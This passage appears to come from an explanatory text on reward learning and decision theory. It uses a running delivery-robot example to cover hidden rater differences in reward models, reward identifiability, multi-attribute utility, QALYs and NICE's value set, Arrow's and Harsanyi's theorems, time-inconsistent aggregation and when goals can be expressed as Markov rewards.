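Raters can also be wrong about what happened during the clip. If the camera doesn't show the robot crushing a parcel, a rater may approve of the delivery. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting ratings with a model of what the rater thought the system had done, and analyses when this leaves the rater's values ambiguous. The program then needs a good model of the rater's beliefs, which it can't check against approval alone.

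### When raters differ in ways the model can't see

Developers usually train a reward model as if all comparisons came from one person. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The developers collect 100 comparisons of each pair but don't record which kind of rater made them.

| Pair | Actual choices | Choices predicted by the best fit |
|---|---|---|
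| A over B | 60 | 42 |
| B over C | 100 | 82 |
| A over C | 60 | 78 |

The best-fitting scores put B above A, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. As in the delivery-slot example, the fit matches each option's total number of wins, and B has 140 wins to A's 120 because it beats C every time. If the developers had left out C, the fitted model would have ranked A first, so its ranking of A and B depends on what else was in the data.

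Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that this happens generally when something the model can't see affects the choices. It need not be a difference in taste. Some raters may have checked whether an answer was true while others judged only how well it read. Their remedy is to estimate a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution warns the developers that raters are responding to something missing from the data, though it doesn't identify what is missing. (How to weigh the preferences of people who really do disagree is a separate problem.)

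### What unlimited data would leave open

More data would resolve some of these ambiguities but not others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Joar Skalse and co-authors, identifies which ones would remain. The table gives several of the paper's results for an observer who has unlimited data, a correct model of how the agent chooses and, where choices are noisy, the correct noise level.

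| What the observer sees | What stays unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| One optimal action in each state | Everything except that it makes those actions optimal; it may be zero |
| How often a Boltzmann agent takes each action | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point |
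| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing, for steps that can occur |

The last row depends on the assumption that raters score clips by partial return, which Marklund and Van Roy reject, so it may be less ideal than it looks.

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do with the reward. Potential shaping stays harmless even on a new map, as long as the discount factor is the same. But how reward is divided among an action's possible results can matter if their probabilities change. Suppose the canal path floods half the time, and the observer learns that taking it is worth 5 on average. The robot may get 10 for a delivered parcel and 0 for a lost one, or 5 for each, or even 0 for a delivered parcel and 10 for a lost one. The robot behaves the same way today in all three cases. If the city then builds a flood wall that keeps the path clear, taking it will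 be worth 10, 5 or 0. If the main road is worth 6, the robot should switch to the canal in the first case but not in the others.

The observer's model of the agent may also be wrong. The robot with a discount factor of 0.9 took the canal path even though a late parcel was worth 6 to its designer. An observer who assumed no discounting would conclude that a late parcel was worth less than 5. More data would only make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that standard methods are very sensitive to errors about discounting and about the effects of actions.

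Watching the same agent in different circumstances helps. If the robot moves to the canal path after the city builds the flood wall, the observer can rule out two of the three possible rewards. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that we can determine a noisily optimal agent's reward up to a constant by observing its behaviour with two different discount factors or in two environments that differ enough. This assumes that the agent's goals stay the same and that it understands each environment. For example, a robot that doesn't know about the flood wall will stay on the main road whatever its reward is.

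An observer can also ask people what they believed. If the party guest later says "I thought it was gin", we have evidence about the guest's belief that we couldn't get from watching them drink. Dietrich and List recommend using such reports along with choices. But making a report is also an action that people take for their own reasons, so to learn from it we have to assume that the guest is sincere and remembers correctly.

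## How are different goods and different people put on one scale?

So far, the robot's deliveries have differed mainly in whether and when the parcel arrived. A real delivery also uses energy, may damage the parcel and affects several people. To give such an outcome a single number, someone has to decide how much of one good makes up for a loss of another, and how much one person's gain makes up for another's loss.

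### Weights and exchange rates

The simplest method is an additive value function, which scores each attribute separately, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a delivery company scores time, energy and damage from 0 for the worst level in the range to 1 for the best. The ranges are 20 to 60 minutes, 100 to 300 watt-hours and $0 to $20 of damage. The weights are 0.4 for time, 0.2 for energy and 0.4 for damage.

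| Route | Time | Energy | Damage | Value | Value if the damage range is $0 to $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 20 min | 200 Wh | $12 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Main road | 40 min | 100 Wh | $4 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Park | 50 min | 160 Wh | $0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The main road, for example, scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is the highest value.

Weights and ranges together set exchange rates. Saving 40 minutes is worth 0.4, so each minute is worth 0.01. In the same way, a watt-hour is worth 0.001 and a dollar of damage 0.02. The company would therefore accept 10 more watt-hours or 50 cents more damage to save a minute. (Researchers have estimated similar exchange rates from language models' choices.)

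In the last column, an engineer has widened the damage range to $100, because the robot may one day carry more valuable parcels, but has kept the same weights. The routes are the same, but the canal path now ranks first because a minute is now worth $2.50 of damage. To keep a minute worth 50 cents, the engineer would have to raise the weight on damage from 40% to about 77%. "Time and damage are equally important" therefore means nothing until we know the ranges. It is better to ask customers whether they would rather cut a delivery from 60 minutes to 20 or cut the damage from $20 to nothing.

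### When attributes can be added

An additive value function requires that the exchange rate between any two attributes not depend on the others, a condition called preferential independence. The condition fails if the company would spend energy to deliver an intact vase sooner but not a smashed one. Debreu showed in 1960 that continuous preferences over outcomes that are certain have an additive value function if at least three attributes matter and every pair meets this condition.

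Lotteries require a stronger condition. Compare two coin tosses:

- Toss 1: the parcel is either on time and intact, or late and damaged.
- Toss 2: the parcel is either on time but damaged, or late but intact.

Both tosses give an even chance of an on-time parcel and an even chance of an intact one, so a customer with an additive utility function must be indifferent between them. But a customer who can cope with only one problem will prefer the second toss.

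Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) gives a form of utility that allows for this. It requires only that preferences between gambles on arrival times don't depend on the parcel's condition, and the reverse. If *u*₁ scores time and *u*₂ scores condition, each from 0 to 1, then

*u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + (1 − *k*₁ − *k*₂)*u*₁*u*₂,

where *k*₁ is the utility of a parcel that is on time but damaged, and *k*₂ of one that is late but intact. Suppose a customer's answers to standard gambles give 0.5 and 0.7. The last term is then −0.2 × *u*₁*u*₂, the first toss has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second has 0.6. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ add up to 1, the last term disappears and the utility is additive. For more attributes, the multiplicative form is

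1 + *Ku* = (1 + *Kk*₁*u*₁)(1 + *Kk*₂*u*₂)(1 + *Kk*₃*u*₃)…,

where *K* is chosen so that the best outcome has a utility of 1.

### Measuring by trade-offs alone

Minutes and dollars already have units, but a robot's courtesy doesn't. In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to get numerical scales for two attributes just from a ranking of their combinations. Their theory is called conjoint measurement. Suppose a customer finds these pairs equally good:

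- a crushed corner after 20 minutes, or an intact parcel after 30
- a crushed corner after 30 minutes, or an intact parcel after 45
- a crushed corner after 45 minutes, or an intact parcel after 70.

Each extra delay exactly offsets the same crushed corner, so the times 20, 30, 45 and 70 minutes are equally spaced in value even though the gaps in minutes grow. Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method relies on the same idea.

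Such a scale exists only if the ranking passes certain tests. One test, double cancellation, can be shown with arrival times *a*, *b* and *c* and conditions *x*, *y* and *z*. If *a* with *y* is at least as good as *b* with *x*, and *b* with *z* is at least as good as *c* with *y*, then *a* with *z* must be at least as good as *c* with *x*. If value is a sum, this follows by adding the two comparisons and cancelling *b* and *y*. Luce and Tukey's method avoids the old objection that nobody could say what it means to add two sensations, because it compares steps on one attribute by the changes they offset on another.

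### Quality-adjusted life years

Health agencies use a utility with two attributes, length and quality of life. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are years of life multiplied by a quality score, which is 1 for full health, 0 for being dead and negative for states worse than death. Suppose a patient would live four years at a quality of 0.5 without treatment, or six years at 0.7 with it. The treatment adds 6 × 0.7 − 4 × 0.5 = 2.2 QALYs. If it costs £55,000 more than current care, each extra QALY costs £25,000.

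The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses this calculation to advise England's health service on what to fund. Patients report their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety on a questionnaire with five levels for each, which allows 5⁵ = 3,125 health states (NICE, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, 2026). A formula called a "value set", based on a survey of the general public, converts each state into a quality score.

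The survey for *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) used the time trade-off method. In a typical question, someone compares ten years in a poor state of health with a shorter life in full health. If they consider 6.4 healthy years equally good, the state scores 0.64. A standard gamble would instead ask them to choose between ten years in the poor state and a gamble that leads to either ten healthy years or immediate death.

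Standard gambles usually give higher scores than time trade-offs, which can happen even if people answer consistently. Suppose someone's utility for healthy years is the square root of their number, and the poor state reduces utility by a fifth. In the standard gamble, they are indifferent between the poor state and a 0.8 chance of full health, so the state scores 0.8. In the time trade-off, they are indifferent between ten years in the poor state and *t* healthy years when √*t* = 0.8 × √10, so *t* is 6.4 and the state scores 0.64. The scores differ because each extra year adds less utility than the last, as Wakker and Deneffe also found, while a QALY counts all years equally.

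Each score is right for its own kind of choice. With the score of 0.64, ten certain years in the poor state are worth 6.4 QALYs, less than the 7 expected QALYs from a 0.7 chance of ten healthy years, but this person prefers the certain years.

### How a new value set changes decisions

NICE says its standard threshold is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY and its threshold for ultra-rare diseases is £100,000 to £300,000. The standard range was previously £20,000 to £30,000. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026), a health minister describes the increase as part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States, so trade policy partly determined the exchange rate between money and health.

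NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new value set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association. The old value set came from preferences collected in the early 1990s. Replacing it can change how much benefit a treatment appears to provide. Suppose the new set raises the score of an untreated illness from 0.5 to 0.65 and the score of the same illness after treatment from 0.7 to 0.78. The measured gain from treatment would then fall from 0.2 to 0.13.

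| What the treatment does | Cost | Old cost per QALY | New cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves one year from untreated to treated quality | £5,000 | £25,000 | £38,500 |
| Adds one year at untreated quality | £15,000 | £30,000 | £23,100 |

When illness is given a higher score, extra years lived with it count for more, but relieving it counts for less. NICE commissioned a reanalysis of 39 past decisions, which showed this pattern. The cost per QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer medicines and rose by a median of 59% for non-cancer medicines that don't extend life, such as those for migraine and psoriasis. The sample was small and not random, but Lamb reports a similar pattern in the trade association's review of 71 appraisals.

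In an equality assessment, *Modular update* (2026), NICE accepted that the change will probably put some disabled people at a disproportionate disadvantage. It plans to brief its committees on the problem and remind them that they can accept other measures of quality of life where the questionnaire works badly.

### The objection from disability

Suppose two patients will die without treatment and would each live ten more years with it, and one has a disability that scores 0.6. Treatment yields 6 QALYs for this patient and 10 for the other. An agency that can afford only one treatment and maximizes QALYs will let the disabled patient die. The National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, calls such reasoning discriminatory in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019) and recommends that Congress ban QALYs from the public insurance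 schemes Medicare and Medicaid. The council also objects to relying on surveys of health preferences that leave out disabled people, who often rate their own lives higher than outsiders do.

Raising the disabled patient's score from 0.6 to 0.9 would only partly solve the problem, because the same score measures both how good the person's life is and how much relief would improve it. Extending the patient's life by ten years would then yield 9 QALYs, but a treatment that relieved the disability would yield only 0.1 QALYs a year instead of 0.4.

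The National Council on Disability later included "equal value of life years gained" in a list of alternatives. In its usual form, this measure gives every added year the same value, whatever the patient's health, and counts improvements in quality of life only during years the patient would have lived anyway. The two patients' treatments then score the same. But a drug that adds a year of good health also scores the same as one that adds a year of severe pain, and a patient choosing between them would hardly consider them equal.

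US law restricts the use of QALYs but doesn't ban them entirely. The statute *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research* (Social Security Administration) prohibits Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. *Value assessment methods* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) barred recipients of federal funding from denying care with any tool that places a lower value on extending life because of disability. The federal health department still puts a price on QALYs when it assesses regulations. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central estimate of $726,000 per QALY if future years are discounted at 3%, or $1,205,000 at 7%. These figures are many times NICE's threshold, but they are based on what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying, whereas NICE's threshold limits what a public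 health service will spend.

Defenders of explicit prices reply that an agency still makes the trade-off when it refuses to set a price. Suppose a school board decides not to spend $2 million on strengthening a building against earthquakes, which would save half a life on average. It has declined to pay $4 million per life, even if nobody calculated that figure. If it then spends $10 million per life on fire safety, it could save more children for the same money by moving some of it to earthquake protection. This is a good argument for stating exchange rates openly, but it doesn't show that the rates should come from QALYs, since the board could compare lives saved without scoring anyone's health.

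### Why one person's units don't match another's

Adding up QALYs treats a healthy year as equally valuable for everyone, which is a choice about how to compare people. NICE makes a different choice by multiplying the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 for the most severe conditions.

In 1938 the economist Lionel Robbins retold a story about a Brahmin who denied that everyone's happiness should count equally, on the grounds that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for this view, but he could think of no observation that would refute it. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical assumption rather than a finding of economics.

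Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities don't put different people on one scale, because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary. Suppose Alice and Bob have to choose a delivery slot to share. Two ways of setting a common scale sound fair. Each person could rate the slots from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, or we could set each person's worst slot to 0 and scale their utilities to add up to 100.

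| Slot | Rated from 0 to 100 (Alice + Bob) | 100 points in total (Alice + Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 100 + 0 = 100 | 83 + 0 = 83 |
| Afternoon | 20 + 90 = 110 | 17 + 47 = 64 |
| Evening | 0 + 100 = 100 | 0 + 53 = 53 |

Afternoon wins by the first method and morning by the second. The second method only multiplies Alice's ratings by 100/120 and Bob's by 100/190, so both sets of numbers describe the same preferences, including those between lotteries. The second method gives Bob less influence because he likes two of the slots, which doesn't seem like a good reason. But the first method gives someone who barely cares about delivery times as much influence as someone whose job depends on them.

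Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the result of the first method. Suppose the company adds a slot at 3 a.m. Alice finds it as bad as evening, and for Bob the drop from morning to 3 a.m. is as large as the drop from evening to morning. Bob's ratings become 50 for morning, 95 for afternoon and 100 for evening, while Alice's stay the same. Morning now wins with a total of 150 to afternoon's 115.

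### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps we could avoid comparing units by using only each person's ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this fails too. With at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A and B.
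- No dictator: no single person's strict preferences always prevail.

Majority voting can produce a cycle. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The proof shows that a rule meeting the first two conditions must have a dictator. A set of people is decisive if the group ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the set does.

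1. Suppose some people can get A ranked above C when everyone else disagrees. Let them rank A, C, X, and let everyone else put C above both A and X. The group then puts A above C and, by unanimity, C above X, so it puts A above X. The others could have ranked A and X either way, so these people are decisive about A and X. Similar steps extend their power to every pair.
2. Everyone together is decisive, by unanimity. Split any decisive set of people into two parts. Let the first part rank A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and everyone else C, A, B. Both parts prefer B to C, so the group does too.
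3. If the group puts A above C, the first part has prevailed alone. If not, C is at least as good as A, so the group puts B above A and the second part has prevailed alone. Either way, by step 1, one part is decisive about everything.
4. Keep splitting until only one person is left. That person is a dictator.

Sen showed in 1970 that the problem remains even when people's utilities are known as well as their rankings, if each person's zero and unit are arbitrary. A rule has to compare utilities between people or violate one of the other conditions. The reward model trained on pooled comparisons violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, because its ranking of answers A and B depended on whether the data included answer C.

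### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi reached a more encouraging result by considering lotteries. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states it for artificial agents that serve several people. Suppose each person's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the group's do too. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

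*V* = *c* + *w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂ + … + *wₙVₙ*.

If a group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its expected utility can depend only on theirs. Mixing two lotteries averages each member's expected utility and the group's in the same proportions. The function that relates them must preserve all such averages, so it has to be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant.

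The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which can even be negative. Pitis accepts negative weights so that a group can oppose a sociopath's wishes when everyone else is indifferent. A stronger condition, that the group prefers whatever some people prefer and nobody opposes, makes every weight positive. The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Pitis suggests using the agent's, which makes sense if the agent is better informed than the people it serves.

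Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to requiring the group's preferences to satisfy the independence axiom. If Alice and Bob want the same slot equally, the weighted sum of their utilities may be the same whether we give it to Alice or toss a coin, but the coin toss seems fairer.

Harsanyi saw the theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being. Sen and, later, John Weymark replied that the numbers in the sum represent preferences between lotteries and needn't measure well-being. The two customers in the earlier example felt the same about a late parcel, but its utility was 0.5 for the first and 0.7 for the second, because the second disliked gambling. If the robot can deliver only one of their parcels, and only late, an equally weighted sum of utilities favours the second customer, although someone adding up their feelings would be indifferent.

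To close this gap, Broome suggested that we may have no precise idea of how much better one outcome is than another except from how we weigh them under risk. If so, 0.5 and 0.7 could be the real amounts of good. But the theorem can't prove this further claim about well-being.

Developers who train a system on many people's judgements also choose how much weight each person gets, often without meaning to. If they pool all the comparisons, someone who submits 1,000 has ten times as much influence as someone who submits 100. A rater who slightly prefers one answer and a rater who finds that answer offensive each contribute one choice, so the data don't show how much more the second rater cares.

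### People with different time preferences

Even with agreed weights, combining people who discount the future differently causes trouble. Pitis's example has two aims, work and play, which could belong to one person or to two users of the same household robot. Each day of play earns a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and each day of work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives these values:

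| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent repeats this calculation every day, it will always decide to play for one more day. It will therefore play forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that if the reward depends only on the current situation and action, no fixed weighting of people who discount the future differently will, in general, keep an agent consistent over time. A consistent agent ranks tomorrow's options today as it will rank them tomorrow. Suppose person 1 has weight *w*₁ and discount factor *γ*₁, and person 2 has *w*₂ and *γ*₂. Today, the agent weights tomorrow's consequences for them by *w*₁*γ*₁ and *w*₂*γ*₂. If it uses the same weights tomorrow and a single discount factor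 *γ*, consistency requires that *w*₁*γ*₁ = *w*₁*γ* and *w*₂*γ*₂ = *w*₂*γ*. If neither weight is zero, both people must have the same discount factor.

The solution is to multiply each person's weight by their own discount factor after every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Playing again before working is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while starting work is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned. This makes the reward for playing depend on the past, but the agent needs to remember only one extra number for each person.

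This consistency puts the impatient user at a disadvantage. After ten days, the weight on work is about 357 times the weight on play, even if the user who likes playing wants to play as much as ever. Pitis therefore proposes "historical discounting", which gradually replaces the old weights with people's current ones.

In a test of this idea, an agent's taste for constant play changes over ten days into a taste for playing once every ten days. An agent that keeps the original weights plays once and then works forever, a plan worth 3.200 by the first day's standard. If the old weights keep 95% of their influence at each step, the agent plays once, works for 23 days and then plays every tenth day. By the same standard, this plan is worth 3.163, about 1% less. An agent that ignores the old weights entirely plays for the first five days, for a value of 2.635.

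## When can a goal be written as a reward for a learning agent?

The household robot with two users needed a reward that depended on the past, because its users discounted the future differently. One person's goal can cause the same difficulty. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a whole history, such as a delivery run, can have a utility. But a learning agent gets its reward one step at a time, so someone has to divide the run's utility among its steps.

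In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count this among three assumptions that have shaped the field. Bowling and colleagues tried to settle the hypothesis by working out exactly which goals it is true of.

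### Rewards that depend on the whole past

There is an easy way to divide up a utility. Whenever the agent takes a step *t* after a history *h*, we pay it the resulting change in utility:

*r*(*t*; *h*) = *u*(*h* followed by *t*) − *u*(*h*).

The rewards for a run then add up to its utility, if the empty history has a utility of 0. For example, a customer may like the robot to ring the bell once before leaving a parcel but hate a second ring.

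| History so far | Utility | Reward for the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 | 1 |
| Ring, ring | −2 | −3 |
| Ring, ring, leave the parcel | 5 | 7 |

The rewards add up to 5, as they should. But ringing earns 1 the first time and −3 the second, so whoever calculates the reward has to remember the first ring. Other goals could depend on any detail of the past. If each step can be any of ten combinations of observation and action, there are 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps, and each could have its own utility. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to calculate such a reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, also doubt that an agent could learn one, because the number of histories grows so quickly with their length.

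Designers therefore usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. The name comes from the Markov property of an environment, where the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. An environment can have this property even if the goal needs memory, as when the bell works the same way every time but the customer gets less patient.

### The Markov reward theorem

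Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. The definition doesn't mention the environment, which only determines which histories can happen and how likely they are. The preferences must meet the four classical conditions (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference. Let *t*·A be step *t* followed by a lottery A. Each step has a discount γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 such that, for any lotteries A and B,

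1/(1 + γ(*t*)) (*t*·A) + γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(*t*)) (*t*·B) + γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*)) A.

Putting step *t* before each of two futures multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(*t*). If γ(*t*) is 1, both sides are fair coin tosses between the two futures, and the agent doesn't mind which future comes after step *t*, even if one is much better than the other.

The theorem states that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a Markov reward *r* and a discount γ for which expected utility represents the preferences, the empty history has a utility of 0, and

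*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*).

The main step of the proof applies the classical theorem to the indifference above, which gives *u*(*t*·A) + γ(*t*)*u*(B) = *u*(*t*·B) + γ(*t*)*u*(A). If we let B be the empty history and call the utility of step *t* alone *r*(*t*), we get the recursion. The rewards are unique except for their unit, so their zero is no longer arbitrary. This fits the earlier finding that subtracting 1 from every step's reward can change the robot's route.

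For example, suppose a robot can wait for a minute (*w*) or deliver (*d*). We give immediate delivery a utility of 10 and ask the company about two short histories:

- Waiting and then delivering is as good as a 0.8 chance of immediate delivery and otherwise nothing, so *u*(*w*·*d*) = 8.
- Nothing is as good as a 10/11 chance of a pointless wait and a 1/11 chance of immediate delivery, so *u*(*w*) = −1.

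The rewards are therefore −1 for waiting and 10 for delivering. Since 8 = −1 + γ(*w*) × 10, the discount for waiting is 0.9. These numbers determine the utility of a three-step history, in which the robot waits twice and then delivers:

*u*(*w*·*w*·*d*) = −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2.

The company should find this history as good as a 0.62 chance of immediate delivery. Suppose it puts the chance at 0.3 instead, because it has to pay a refund after a second wait. Its preferences may still meet the classical conditions, but no Markov reward for these steps represents them.

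Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds all the rewards and discounts from preferences about histories of one or two steps. The theorem now has a formal version in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

Ranking policies requires a further assumption, because a policy may run forever. Bowling and colleagues consider one policy at least as good as another if, beyond some number of steps, its lottery over histories is always at least as good. Under this rule, a robot that stops to charge its battery can do worse at first and still have the better policy. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats this link between histories and policies as an assumption separate from the five conditions, and suggests exploring alternatives. If two policies alternate forever in which has the better lottery, the rule ranks neither above the other, even though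 the preferences over histories are complete.

### Discounting as part of the goal

In this theorem, the discount comes from the preferences, so an engineer can't choose it for convenience. If a customer cares only whether the parcel ends up on time, late or lost, the discount must be 1 during the delivery. The robot that took the canal path because its discount factor was 0.9 was pursuing a different goal from this customer's. The discount can also vary from step to step. A discount of 0 marks the end of an episode, since nothing afterwards counts.

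*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example of preferences that no fixed discount below 1 can represent. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. It can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path forever has a utility of 100, the high path 50 and the middle path 0. Pitis also assigns utilities to several plans that include jumps. With a discount of 0.9, the rewards that give the best plans their assigned utilities make staying on the high path worth −30 and staying on the middle path worth −20, which reverses their order. This happens because the difference in utility between jumping now and jumping one step later determines the reward for that step, and a fixed discount then determines the value of staying on the path forever.

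Pitis proves that for any fixed discount below 1, there is a reward that makes the best policy optimal and gives it the correct value. That reward may rank other policies wrongly, which matters if the agent never finds the best one.

Pitis therefore lets the discount vary with the state and action, and even exceed 1, as long as the distant future eventually counts for little. For example, collecting a valuable parcel might double the importance of everything the robot does next. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) derives the same kind of multiplier from preferences over histories. The table compares what each paper adds to the classical conditions.

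| Source | Added conditions | Utility of a step and its future |
|---|---|---|
| Pitis | The past doesn't affect preferences; actions in situations that can't arise don't matter; plans rank the same before and after the current action; following a plan for long enough is almost as good as following it forever | Reward + positive multiplier × future |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Memorylessness: putting the same past in front of two futures doesn't change which is better | Reward + positive multiplier × future |
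| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Additivity: the same holds when the futures are parts of larger lotteries | Reward + future |
| Bowling and colleagues | Temporal γ-indifference | Reward + discount between 0 and 1 × future |

Bowling and colleagues prove that their condition is equivalent to memorylessness if γ can be any positive number, and to additivity if γ is always 1. The company's preferences in the waiting example are memoryless but not additive, because a wait reduces the importance of what follows.

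Pitis's conditions apply to preferences between pairs of a starting state and a policy. Pitis admits that these preferences are hard to find out, since an agent only ever chooses between policies from the state it is in. It is easier to ask about preferences between histories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider goals for which only the starting and final states matter. Chess is an example, but gymnastics isn't, because the judges score the whole routine.

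### Goals that no Markov reward can express

Abel and colleagues start with a particular environment and ask whether any Markov reward makes the acceptable policies better than the rest. Their simplest interesting example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state.

Suppose a robot travels back and forth between a depot and a door, and shows a green or red light at each. Its owner wants the two lights to be different colours but doesn't mind which is which. Let *V*(green, red) be the expected return of showing green at the depot and red at the door. With a Markov reward, the light at the depot doesn't affect the reward at the door, so

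*V*(green, red) + *V*(red, green) = *V*(green, green) + *V*(red, red).

Both sides contain the same four rewards with the same discounts, so they are equal. But if both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger. The same problem arises for a robot that may move across a grid in any direction, as long as it never changes direction.

If the owner objected only to red at both places, a reward of 1 for each green light would work. The four policies would receive total rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 per round trip, ignoring discounting. But by the equation above, no reward could make the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse. Whether a reward can express a goal therefore depends on whether the acceptable policies have to tie. It is much easier to make a single desired policy optimal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that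 this can be done with a reward of 1 for the action the policy would take in each state and −1 for any other.

These failures also occur in randomly generated examples. In tests on small environments, most with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of the sets but not all. They could express fewer of the sets when the policies within a set differed more from each other.

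Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but the designer must know the environment to use it. They prove that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both, so a reward designed for one environment may be wrong in another.

In Bowling and colleagues' terms, the owner's preferences about lights violate temporal γ-indifference, because red at the door is better if the robot showed green at the depot and worse if it showed red. Another example from Abel and colleagues ranks two policies that differ only in a state the robot never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such rankings because both policies produce the same histories. This seems reasonable, since an engineer may care what the robot would do in a fire, but only because a fire might happen.

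### Adding memory to the state

A designer can often make it possible to write a goal as a reward by adding information to the state. If the state includes the colour of the last light, a reward of 1 for showing a different colour represents the owner's goal. If the state includes whether the robot has already rung the bell, the first and second rings count as different steps, so they can have different rewards.

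The designer can hold the extra memory instead of the robot. Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective if the agent can calculate the reward from its own observations, and objective if a designer holds the preferences and sends the agent a reward. The designer may see things that the agent doesn't, such as a crushed parcel in footage from the customer's doorstep camera. The theorem then applies to histories of the designer's observations, and the designer discounts the rewards before sending them.

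A designer who remembers the first ring can therefore give a reward of −3 for the second. But even with this reward, the robot can't learn to ring exactly once if it has no memory of the first ring, because it can't tell whether it has already rung.

Every yes-or-no fact added to the state can double the number of states, so 20 facts could multiply it by about a million. Pitis describes a method that adds fewer states by merging histories that end in the same state and lead to the same preferences about the future. Even this method can require uncountably many states when the original environment has only finitely many. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines preferences relative to the chosen states, which makes that choice explicit.

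Enlarging the state also makes the reward hypothesis easier to satisfy, much as splitting outcomes did for the conditions on rational preference. If the state contains the entire history, the change-in-utility reward is a Markov reward, so every goal that meets the classical conditions can be written as one. The hypothesis then adds nothing to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

More memory doesn't help when a goal violates the classical conditions. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that should get a high average return with low variance. It receives a first reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose its score is the average return minus 3 times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, for a score of 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1, so the best policy requires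 remembering the first reward.

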